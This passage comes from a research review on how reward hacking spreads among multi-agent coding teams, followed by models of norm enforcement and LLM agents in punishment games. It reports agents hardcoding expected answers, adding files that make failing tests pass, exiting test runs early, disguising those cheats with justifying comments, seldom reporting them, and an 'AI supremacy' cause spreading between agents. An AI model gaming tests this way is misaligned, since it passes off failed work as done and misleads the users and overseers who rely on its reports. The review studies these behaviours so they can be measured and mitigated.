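The deviant message produced only 14 more cheaters among 420 agents than silence did, and DeepSeek accounted for 12 of them. Honest messages had a larger effect, producing 30 fewer cheaters than silence, and DeepSeek accounted for 20 of that drop. Both effects hold up statistically when agents are compared with others on the same model and task, but they reflect the few models whose behavior could still change.

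Ozer and colleagues found that timing explained part of the pattern. In 86 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the expected answer into its code before its first test run, and it never opened the chat afterwards. DeepSeek and Qwen usually tried an honest solution first, so they received the message before settling on an approach. Timing does not explain the results for Gemini, which had rarely cheated by then and nearly always read the message, yet cheated almost every time regardless of the message's content.

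The honest peer's success seems at odds with Vaid's finding that honest failures encouraged cheating. The results may differ because the honest peer explained its failure. It told its teammates that it had deliberately left the test failing and had reported the fault, whereas Vaid's agents saw only code that had failed.

Agents that cheated were more likely to excuse cheating as normal after the deviant message (13.7 per cent) than when the peer was silent (3.4 per cent). For DeepSeek agents, the figures were 35.6 and 2.1 per cent. The agents that used this excuse presented one colleague's remark as a rule of the group, as when a Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". Few repeated that everyone did it. This shows that agents will attribute a norm to a group on very little evidence, but not that the supposed norm caused the cheating, because agents that would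 have cheated anyway could also use the excuse.

The agents rarely rebuked the deviant. They posted in 9 of the 140 teams that received the deviant message, and only two agents, both running on Claude Opus, urged the cheater to tell its user. Agents on some models reported the cheating to their users far more often. Opus mentioned it in 90 per cent of its final reports, and in 97 per cent when the instructions stated that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Sonnet did so in 87 per cent either way. The other models ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, though GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message and so could not report it. Across all models, mentioning the auditor made little difference to reporting (31 per cent against 29). However, it roughly doubled the share of agents that broke their instructions by discussing their own tasks in the chat, from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Many of these posts drew attention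 to the faulty test, so the agents may have been trying to inform the auditor.

### Why one study found a huge effect and the other a small one

The two headline comparisons, 94 against 4 per cent and 66.2 against 62.9, measure different things. Ozer and colleagues' agents had much less room to change, since four of the seven models either never cheated or always cheated when the peer was silent. Their instructions stated that the task was accepted when all tests passed, the same information that raised cheating from 6 to 44 per cent in Vaid's experiments. The instructions also added pressure from earlier failures, and they banned editing the test file but did not expressly ban writing in the expected answer.

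The signals also differed in strength. Vaid's agents could read working code for the same problem, usually with an official label. Ozer and colleagues' agents could read only a short message about somebody else's problem, and a fifth of the agents whose team had a message did not open it. Since most of these models cheated without help, they hardly needed to be shown how. The message could instead change whether cheating seemed acceptable, and DeepSeek's large response in both directions suggests that this sometimes mattered.

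With different instructions, a peer's example may have no effect. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash similar impossible repairs to real software. Some agents read that a peer had edited a protected test without penalty, while others read that the system had reversed the peer's edit as a violation. No agent edited a protected test in these 104 episodes. Most of the instructions warned agents not to treat a peer's conduct as authorisation, but agents also made no edits in the 30 episodes without that warning. A forged message claiming that a person in charge had approved the edit did lead to three edits, two by Sol and one by Gemini. This fits the view that permission matters and that agents distinguish a peer from an authority, but most groups contained seven episodes or fewer.

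Sol cheated in every episode of one study but never edited a protected test after a peer's example in Zhang's study, which is a reason not to treat cheating as a fixed trait of a model. However, Zhang counted only edits to the tests, not code written to fit them.

### Claude's two records

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either November study. In Vaid's experiments, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it had noticed the opportunity to cheat. However, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, was among the models most ready to copy cheating.

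Hu and colleagues used small open-weight models to produce the original cheats. They trained the models on documents describing weaknesses in a testing system, then rewarded them for passing tests until they learned to exploit those weaknesses. One of these source models usually added a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Another usually ended the test program before it could record a failure. The researchers then showed other agents 3, 5 or 10 of a source model's submissions as examples of the team's earlier successes, and gave them a new problem.

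| Model | 3 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24.9 |

*Percentage of submissions that cheated after examples from the source that used a configuration file. The last column gives the percentage of initially failed episodes in which the agent went on to cheat (Hu and colleagues).*

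The fall in copying from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, and then to zero for Opus 5.5 in the other studies, may reflect better training, but the conditions also changed. Hu and colleagues gave agents no rule against the shortcut and told them that the testing system would automatically load any extra files. A configuration file taken from a colleague's successful work can look like a normal part of the setup. When the examples came from the source that simply ended the test program, Opus 4.7 copied in only 15 to 19 per cent of cases. Running Opus 5.5 under Hu and colleagues' instructions, or Opus 4.7 under Vaid's, would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

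A model that rarely copies on its first attempt may still cheat later. GPT-5.5 almost never copied at first, but it cheated in a quarter of the episodes where its first attempt failed and it had to try again. Hu and colleagues add that some weaker models may have copied little because they could not reproduce the trick.

Models also differ on tasks other than programming. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models recommend suppliers under a rule that required environmentally certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. News about other agents, such as a peer escaping an audit, was one of several pressures that produced large failures.

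### When a shortcut outlives its source

Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating continues after the original cheater leaves. They formed chains in which each agent learned from its predecessor's successful submissions. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that an agent failed at least half the time when working honestly, cheating persisted in several chains, and it increased in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

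Their condition for growth follows from counting what the next agent will see. Suppose 1 per cent of the successful submissions are cheats and each agent reads five of them. About 5 per cent of agents then see one cheat. If 4 per cent of those adopt it, cheats make up 0.2 per cent of all new attempts. When 80 per cent of honest attempts succeed, cheats are about 0.25 per cent of the new successes, and the practice is dying out. When only 10 per cent succeed, cheats are about 2 per cent of the new successes, and the practice is spreading. In general, while cheats are still rare, their share is multiplied at each step by

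ℛ = *k*θ₁/*u*₀

Here *k* is the number of examples, θ₁ is the probability that an agent adopts a cheat after seeing exactly one, and *u*₀ is the success rate of agents that see none. Cheating grows if ℛ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The formula assumes that agents never invent the cheat themselves.

It also shows why an impossible task is so dangerous. No honest attempt can succeed, so even if few agents cheat, every accepted submission is a cheat, and a team that learns only from accepted work has no honest examples to learn from.

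The cheats changed along the Gemini chains. Later agents hid the early exit inside normal-looking code and added comments justifying it, which became more frequent and more persuasive. Qwen3 235B cheated in 87.1 per cent of cases after seeing ten examples from the sixth agent in a Gemini chain, compared with 15.6 per cent after examples from the original source. Copying can therefore select for versions that are easier to copy, even if no agent is trying to spread them.

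Separate reviewer agents blocked most cheats. Every reviewer tested reduced the number of cheats that a team delivered, but all of them also rejected some genuine solutions. Most let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. These test results also misled agents that assigned work. Several rewarded the cheating agent with more tasks than they gave an honest version of the same model, though the group did not adopt the cheating agent's methods.

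### From shortcuts to goals

An agent that copies a shortcut may still be trying to pass the tests and have changed only its view of which methods are allowed. If it had acquired a new goal, its behavior should also change on other tasks and stay changed once the example is gone.

Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty file. When both problems came in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on text still in the context, which often included the agent's own earlier cheat. This is consistent with a habit within a conversation and is little evidence of a lasting goal.

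Chang, Luss and colleagues looked for a broader change in character in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (May 2026). Three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone betrays. Before and after the games, the agents answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, one player was told to be benevolent and another to win by any means, including deception.

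The neutral Llama 3.3 70B agent's score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 points out of 100 after games with the malicious player, and by a statistically insignificant 6 points after games among neutral players. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose by 25 points with the malicious player and 14 points without. GPT-OSS 120B's score hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 72B's fell by 8 or 9 points in both cases. For DeepSeek, the competition itself thus accounted for much of the increase, and the malicious player for the rest.

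Repeating the agents' original instructions during the games made the drift worse, with increases of 45 points for Llama and 38 for DeepSeek. Chang and colleagues argue that those instructions leave out the cooperative traits a model has by default. A simpler reason may be that the instructions began by calling the agent a competitive game player. Adding statements of the model's own initial traits, such as the importance of treating people kindly, nearly removed the drift on this measure.

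These results are based on what agents said about themselves and don't show whether they later betrayed more partners. An agent that answers a questionnaire just after a ruthless game may also still be playing its role from the game. The study therefore shows that interacting with badly behaved agents can change how some models describe themselves, but not that the models have adopted those agents' goals.

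More direct evidence comes from *Mind Viruses*, in which Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an agent with a cause to promote in a team of six coding agents. They counted another agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly argued for the cause. An agent devoted to whale welfare converted agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, some of which began a project to preserve whale sounds. The cause of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Harmful causes generally spread less well than harmless ones. The results show that goals can spread between agents, but the researchers had refined the planted agent's instructions over successive generations to make its cause spread better.

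A brief warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating in their instructions from the start, yet most of them still copied an accepted cheat. The difference makes sense, because a foreign cause takes an agent away from its task, while a shortcut appears to complete it.

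## Models of punishment and the norms it can sustain

The teammates who warned against cheating in Vaid's experiments were defending a rule the experimenter had set. If a team regards a shortcut as normal, its members could just as well rebuke an agent that refuses to take it. Whether a sanction corrects an outlier therefore depends on what the group sanctions. Models of human societies suggest that a group can keep punishing its members for the wrong things for a long time.

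### Cooperation or anything else

The best-known argument comes from Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, more successful strategies spread through the group. A "moralistic" strategy complies with the norm and punishes both members who don't comply and members who fail to punish. Once moralists are common, and if punishment is severe enough, no rival strategy is more successful and the norm persists. The result holds for any behaviour that puts the individual at a disadvantage, whether or not it benefits the group.

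Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, give a formula for when a norm holds. If accidental breaches are rare enough to ignore, complying pays when

*Npρ* > *C*

Here *N* is the number of members who could punish a breach, *p* is the share of them who do, *ρ* is the penalty each punisher imposes, and *C* is what a member saves by breaking the norm. Henrich and Boyd assume that the norm benefits the group, but the size of the benefit does not appear in the condition, because a member receives what the others contribute whether or not it complies. If the norm harmed the group, the size of the harm would not appear either, for the same reason.

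For example, suppose the five coding agents earn points for their work and have one of two norms. The helpful norm is to report every failing test. An agent that complies loses 3 points through the effort, and each of its four colleagues gains 2 points. The harmful norm is never to question a diagnosis in the project notes. An agent that complies loses 3 points through wasted work, and each colleague loses 2 points because errors stay in the notes. Under either norm, each colleague fines an agent 1 point for breaking it.

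| | Helpful norm | Harmful norm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 5 | −11 |
| One agent breaks the norm and pays four fines | 4 | −12 |
| One agent breaks the norm and pays nothing | 8 | −8 |
| Nobody complies | 0 | 0 |

*Points per round for each agent, or for the one that breaks the norm. For simplicity, fining costs nothing here.*

Breaking either norm saves an agent 3 points but brings a 4-point fine, so an agent that does so alone ends up 1 point worse off. Each agent would gain 11 points if the whole team dropped the harmful norm, but the first agent to drop it loses. If colleagues notice only some breaches, the expected fine is 4 points multiplied by the chance that each colleague notices. Both norms fail once that chance falls below three-quarters, so better monitoring strengthens the harmful norm as much as the helpful one.

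The formula shows which norms can last, but not which ones a group will adopt. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable. They argue that helpful norms can still prevail over time, because people imitate members of neighbouring groups that are doing better. A team of agents that never sees another team can't learn from others in this way. Being able to leave would also help, since earning nothing alone is better than earning −11 in the group. However, agents that a developer has assigned to a team usually can't leave.

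### The second-order problem

An agent usually loses something by punishing another. If it loses half a point for each fine it imposes in the example, an agent that complies but never fines anyone earns more than one that complies and fines. Every agent would then prefer to leave the fining to others. This second-order problem can quickly undo a norm. If two of the four colleagues stop fining, a breach saves 3 points and draws only 2 in fines, so an agent gains by breaking the norm.

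Fehr and Gächter's players paid to punish even when they could not benefit from it, so people evidently overcome the problem somehow. One answer is to punish those who fail to punish, but that also requires a sacrifice from whoever does it, so the same problem arises again.

Henrich and Boyd's solution relies on conformity. Members of their groups mostly copy whoever earns most, but they also give some weight to copying whatever is common. When nearly everyone complies, there is little to punish, so punishers earn only slightly less than members who never punish. A slight tendency to do what most others do is then enough to keep them punishing. The weight it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, is approximately

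*eφ*/*ρ*

where *e* is the rate of accidental breaches and *φ* is the cost of imposing a penalty. With accidents in 1 per cent of cases and fines that cost half as much to impose as to receive, the weight is 0.005. Keeping people cooperating without any punishment would take a weight above 0.5.

Each further level of punishment, such as punishing non-punishers, multiplies the required weight by the group size times the accident rate. In a group of five, this factor is 0.05, so the next level needs a weight of only 0.00025. As long as the factor is below 1, any amount of conformity is enough to stabilise punishment at some level. Punishment at that level makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to following the norm itself. Conformity can therefore sustain a norm even if no member would follow it merely because others do.

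Punishers can also coordinate. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often punish free riders as a group. In their model, members can signal that they are willing to punish and then act only if enough others signal too, so no one bears the burden of a futile punishment alone. Agents that share a chat could coordinate this way with little effort.

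### Axelrod's metanorms

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the second-order problem, testing whether punishing those who fail to punish could keep a group cooperating. He called a norm about enforcing another norm a metanorm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his simulation and described it in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and loses every other agent 1. Before each choice, the program draws *S*, the probability that any given agent will see the defection, and the potential defector knows this value. An agent defects when *S* is below its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. The punisher loses 2 points and the target loses 9. After four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those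 well below leave none, and some of the copies undergo small random changes.

Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse because vengeful agents lose points when they punish. He then added the metanorm, which let agents punish any agent they noticed letting a defection pass. Each punishment took 9 points from the punished agent and, as before, 2 from the punisher. Cooperation became established in all five runs.

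Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm simulation 1,000 times, for up to a million generations each. Cooperation was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

The norm's success contributes to its collapse. When everyone is fully vengeful, the stable level of boldness is about 0.024, so agents defect only when each other agent's chance of noticing, *S*, is below 2.4 per cent. A witness that does not punish such a defection is just as unlikely to be caught. If 18 other agents might notice and take 9 points each, its expected loss is 162*S*, which is less than the 2 points it saves by not punishing whenever *S* is below about 1.2 per cent. Forgiving agents then do better, vengefulness declines, and bolder agents eventually benefit from defecting. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance during long periods without defections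 to punish.

The result also depends on other details. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the cost and penalty of metapunishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller values more realistic, because people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble at colleagues for not complaining. The norm also collapsed quickly when the program chose which agents to copy by comparing random pairs. But raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 established the norm in almost every run. More agents then defected where others could see them, which created more opportunities to punish witnesses that did nothing.

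*Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* objects that Axelrod's agents can access information they would not have in practice, including one another's private strategies. It proposes agents that learn from their own experience and punish a non-punisher only if they saw the original defection themselves.

Metanorms can therefore support a norm, but the simulations give little reason to expect that support to last indefinitely. This applies to helpful norms and presumably to harmful ones, which need the same enforcement.

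### A pointless taboo that helped

The agents in these models have built-in strategies. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead studied agents that had to learn how to punish and what to avoid. The agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a neural network starts with random behaviour and training gradually adjusts its weights to increase the reward it earns.

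Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time in a small two-dimensional world full of berries. A berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. Agents could also hit one another with a beam. The agent that fired it lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that only the others could see, and hitting a marked agent earned the attacker a net 15 points. The third added a "silly rule", the researchers' term for the same taboo on a harmless berry.

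Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo against eating it. The poison took effect too late for them to connect it with the berry, but the penalty for breaking the taboo came sooner. Even an agent that knows nothing about poison loses points on average by eating a 4-point berry if the chance of a 35-point penalty is above about 11 per cent. Groups with a taboo eventually scored more in total than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

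Groups with both the silly rule and the useful taboo earned significantly more than groups with only the useful taboo during the fourth and fifth tenths of training. They had more violations to punish early on, so they learned to punish sooner, and swift punishment then taught them to avoid the poisonous berry. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with a marked agent, those trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent sooner. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to be poisoned less later (correlation −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

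This does not mean that arbitrary rules are good for groups in general. The benefit was temporary, and it depended on the group also having a useful rule to enforce. The researchers also chose the taboos and rewarded agents for enforcing them, which removed the second-order problem. Köster and colleagues note that the two taboos looked the same to agents that had not worked out the effect of the poison. A group with only the silly rule would presumably have learned to enforce it just as diligently, leaving everyone worse off.

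### Learning the norm from other agents' punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the norm emerge. Every agent could see each opportunity one agent had to zap another, and whether it did. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then received a bonus for zapping behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping any other behaviour. The agents therefore had a built-in motive to punish as the group did, but had to learn which behaviours to punish.

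In one game, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half got twice as much from green, and none preferred blue. Planting took time that an agent could have spent eating, so agents also had an incentive to free-ride. Each agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and turned grey after eating, which made free riders easy to spot.

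Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier concentrated more on one colour than groups of ordinary learning agents, and earned more even after losses from being zapped. They did not zap more often, so the gain came from a change in which agents they zapped. In another game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the classifier again raised the group's earnings. The classifier helped less when agents could learn only from the zaps they saw themselves.

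Some groups settled on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those that did not, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. A complete change to red would have doubled the reward per berry for half the agents without reducing it for the other half, but an agent that began planting red would have invited punishment. The rule was harmful although no one had designed it to be, and it is an example of the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title.

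The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point in training. When they kept learning, earnings in the pollution game rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues are not certain why, but the networks may have lost the ability to respond to conduct that no longer occurred. That would resemble Galan and Izquierdo's simulations, in which vengefulness declined when there was nothing to punish.

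### How far this applies to language models

Punishment affects these trained agents and language-model agents differently. Köster and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge, saw only coloured pixels and learned over hundreds of millions of steps, with punishment changing their weights. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text about rules and disapproval, and a fine or rebuke normally changes only its context. The model may infer a norm from a single message, as some of Ozer and colleagues' agents did, or ignore a loss of points that a trained agent would learn to avoid.

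The motives for punishing also differ. Köster and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing, while Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded theirs for punishing as the group did. A language model may not have a comparable motive, although a prompt can supply one. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) wrote Boyd and Richerson's strategies, including the moralist's, into the prompts of eight language-model agents that shared restaurant bills. They report that the agents followed these strategies, which shows that models can carry out such a strategy when instructed but leaves open whether they would arrive at it themselves.

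The models' calculations about penalties may still apply even if the agents do not learn. If a developer keeps the agents that other agents rate highly and replaces the rest, strategies that please the group will spread, much as successful strategies do in the evolutionary models. If agents give each other low ratings for disagreement, the developer will gradually remove those most willing to disagree.

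### When the majority is wrong

These models predict that when most of a group is wrong, enforcement will protect the error and penalise the member who is right. In the example of the harmful norm, suppose the notes attribute the failing test to the network, and the fifth agent has found the rounding error that caused it. If the agent says so, it saves 3 points of wasted work but loses 4 points in fines, so it does better to keep quiet even if it remains certain that it is right.

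Harsher fines also raise the number of agents who must question the notes before the group can correct the error. When each fine is 1 point and two of the five agents question the notes, only three colleagues are left to fine them, and each of the two breaks even. Questioners come out ahead if there are at least three of them. When each fine is 2 points, there must be at least four.

Metanorms make matters worse, because agents that privately agree with the outlier may punish it to avoid being punished for not doing so. Galan and Izquierdo point out that Axelrod's agents have no other reason to punish. Rebukes from such agents and unanimity in such a group are no evidence that the group is right, since the threat of punishment would produce both even if it were wrong.

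Sanctions can correct a wrong majority if they depend on something other than the majority's opinion. If the team fined agents whose diagnosis failed an independent check, instead of agents who disagreed with the notes, the four that blamed the network would be fined and the fifth would not. Similarly, Köster and colleagues' useful taboo worked because the researchers knew which berry was poisonous and attached the penalty to it. But the check has to be sound. In the experiments on reward hacking, the visible tests were also independent of the agents' opinions, but one of them was faulty, so the system rejected the honest work.

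## Punishing, rewarding and reporting by language-model agents

The agents in those simulations punished others because researchers had built in the strategy or rewarded it. Language models already have habits from their training, and researchers have tested whether these include punishing other agents by having the models play the punishment games that economists use with people.

### A choice between two groups

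In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with seven agents over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among all the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens for sanctions and kept any they did not spend. Each token spent either rewarded another member with 1 token or fined them 3.

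If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute the full 20 tokens, each earns 52 tokens: 32 from the pool and 20 left unspent. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. A lone free rider among six full contributors keeps all 40 of its tokens and gets 27.4 from the pool, for a total of 67.4. That is 15.4 more than it would earn by contributing, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to fine it.

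Rewards could also make free riding unprofitable, but many more tokens would have to change hands. Each agent would need to give every contributor about 2.6 tokens per round, so that a free rider missed out on 15.4. Fines cost nothing as long as nobody free rides, but each token spent on a fine removes four from the group, whereas a reward only moves a token from one member to another.

### Rewards where people used fines

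| Players | Average contribution | Free riding | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
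| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

*Contributions are in tokens out of 20, and free riding means contributing 5 or fewer (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues). The figures for people come from the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach on which the game is based.*

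People punished about five times for every three rewards, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama's groups contributed as much as people did, with roughly one punishment for every 17 rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that such agents understand deterrence. The rewards may not have sustained cooperation, since agents that all reward one another equally gain nothing overall. Llama might have contributed just as much without sanctions.

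The paper's title refers to the bottom half of the table, where the models that reason before answering contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent explained that, without sanctions, contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. But across the three o3-mini settings, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, which doesn't fit the claim that reasoning causes free riding. The high-effort o3-mini setting and o1-preview also had only one run each.

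Agents can punish often with little apparent effect. All the medium-effort o3-mini agents joined the sanctioning group and punished fairly often, yet their contributions hardly changed over the game. Judging by their reported earnings, fines destroyed four or five tokens per agent per round.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

These models are now old. The closest 2026 replications use newer or smaller open-weight models and drop the choice of group and the rewards, which leaves a game close to Fehr and Gächter's. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of four agents play ten rounds with and without punishment. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, in one case by 53 per cent of an agent's endowment.

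Part of the explanation is that punishment had little to correct. People's contributions tend to decline over the rounds unless punishment prevents it. In Bin Tareaf's games without punishment, however, contributions rose with seven of eleven models, stayed level with three and fell with one. By the last round, agents running on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were giving nearly everything.

For the median model, at least one agent bought punishment anyway in 97 per cent of runs. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84), and did not change in the two models that never punished, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Punishment may have discouraged agents from contributing, but falling contributions could also have led agents to punish more.

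*Bias Cascade* (2026) found the opposite in a public goods game. Agents punished in every run, and final contributions were always higher than without punishment. Contributions stayed higher after the initial punishment, although nobody punished again. This is how deterrence should work, so language-model agents can evidently respond to fines as people do. Finding out whether they will in a given team requires testing the model and instructions that the team will use.

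### Fining the largest contributors

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a June 2026 draft by Teo, also examined whom agents punished. The agents again played the four-player game, running on six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. Punishment lowered final contributions at every size, by up to 2.3 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens.

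| Model size (parameters) | Change in final contribution | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | −0.51 | −0.25 |

*Contributions are in tokens (Teo).*

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Economists call this antisocial punishment, and it is much more common in some human societies than in others. If the slope for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is in punishment points, each of which took 3 tokens from the target, an agent lost almost 2 tokens to fines for each extra token it contributed. It already lost 0.6 tokens by contributing that token, so the fines roughly quadrupled its total loss.

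People often punish antisocially out of revenge, when free riders strike back at those who fined them. Teo found no sign of revenge among the agents, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it gave in the next. At two of the three model sizes, agents already punished antisocially in the first round, before any had a reason for revenge. The agents may have made a mistake. The prompt listed what each member had put in the pot and asked for a number from 0 to 10 for each, so a small model that matched large numbers with large numbers would produce the same pattern. That would also fit the largest model's behavior, since it mostly fined low contributors.

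However, antisocial punishment does not explain why contributions fell, because they fell most at 3 billion parameters, where fines were unrelated to contributions. Teo also treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication, since it changed with both prompt wording and model size.

The possibility that agents will punish high contributors matters for any plan to let agents discipline one another. Suppose three agents contribute 5 tokens each and a fourth contributes 20. Fehr and Gächter's players fined those who gave less than the rest of their group. Agents that did the same would fine the three, and contributions would probably rise. Agents that punish high contributors would fine the fourth until it gave 5 as well. The rules and the size of the fines are the same in both cases, but the second group suppresses an outlier that was doing what the group needed. A developer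 who counts only how often agents sanction one another could not distinguish the two groups.

### When the model sets the fine

Punishment can also fail because it is too mild. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested this in their restaurant game, where Llama 3 70B agents sat at two tables of four and each table split its bill equally. An agent could order a cheap meal or a more expensive one that it preferred, and the others would pay most of the difference. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the more expensive meal until another agent punished them. Two other types, one of them Boyd and Richerson's moralists, punished agents that ordered it. A fourth type cooperated but never punished.

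After each of ten rounds, a formula set the probability that an agent would adopt the strategy of another agent chosen at random, based on the difference in their earnings. If the other agent was 3 points ahead, the probability was 95 per cent.

When the researchers let the model decide the cost of punishment, reluctant cooperators took over from both starting mixes of strategies, in one case by the second round. When they set the fine at three or six times what it cost to impose, the punishing types displaced the reluctant cooperators. The model apparently chose fines too small to make the more expensive meal a bad deal. The researchers ran each combination of starting mix and fine only once, and the formula, not the agents, spread the successful strategies. But the result suggests that a developer who relies on peer sanctions should set their size instead of leaving it to the agents.

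### Told payoffs, familiar games and anonymous players

The prompts in most of these games give the exact cost and effect of a fine. An agent in a coding team has no such figures, so it would have to guess whether a rebuke will change a colleague's behaviour and whether it is worth the time.

Public goods games are also common in economics textbooks, so a model may repeat what players usually do without working out the best move. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can reject the offer, normally leaving both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. In a changed version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it earned more by rejecting any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, the one trained to reason, used that threshold. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 points but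 accepted 33 and 37, which matches what people do in the ordinary game but earned it less than rejecting those offers would have.

Irrelevant details of a prompt can also change how agents behave. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B. If a study measures the effect of punishment with a single prompt, part of that effect could therefore come from the prompt's layout.

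The players were also anonymous. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers every round, and Teo promised agents in the prompt that nobody would learn who had punished them. Agents could not build a reputation or single out a persistent free rider, but they also did not have to fear retaliation. Deployed agents often have fixed names and leave records of their work, which could make sanctions more accurate or make agents more reluctant to impose them.

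### Agreeing on a rule for a shared lake

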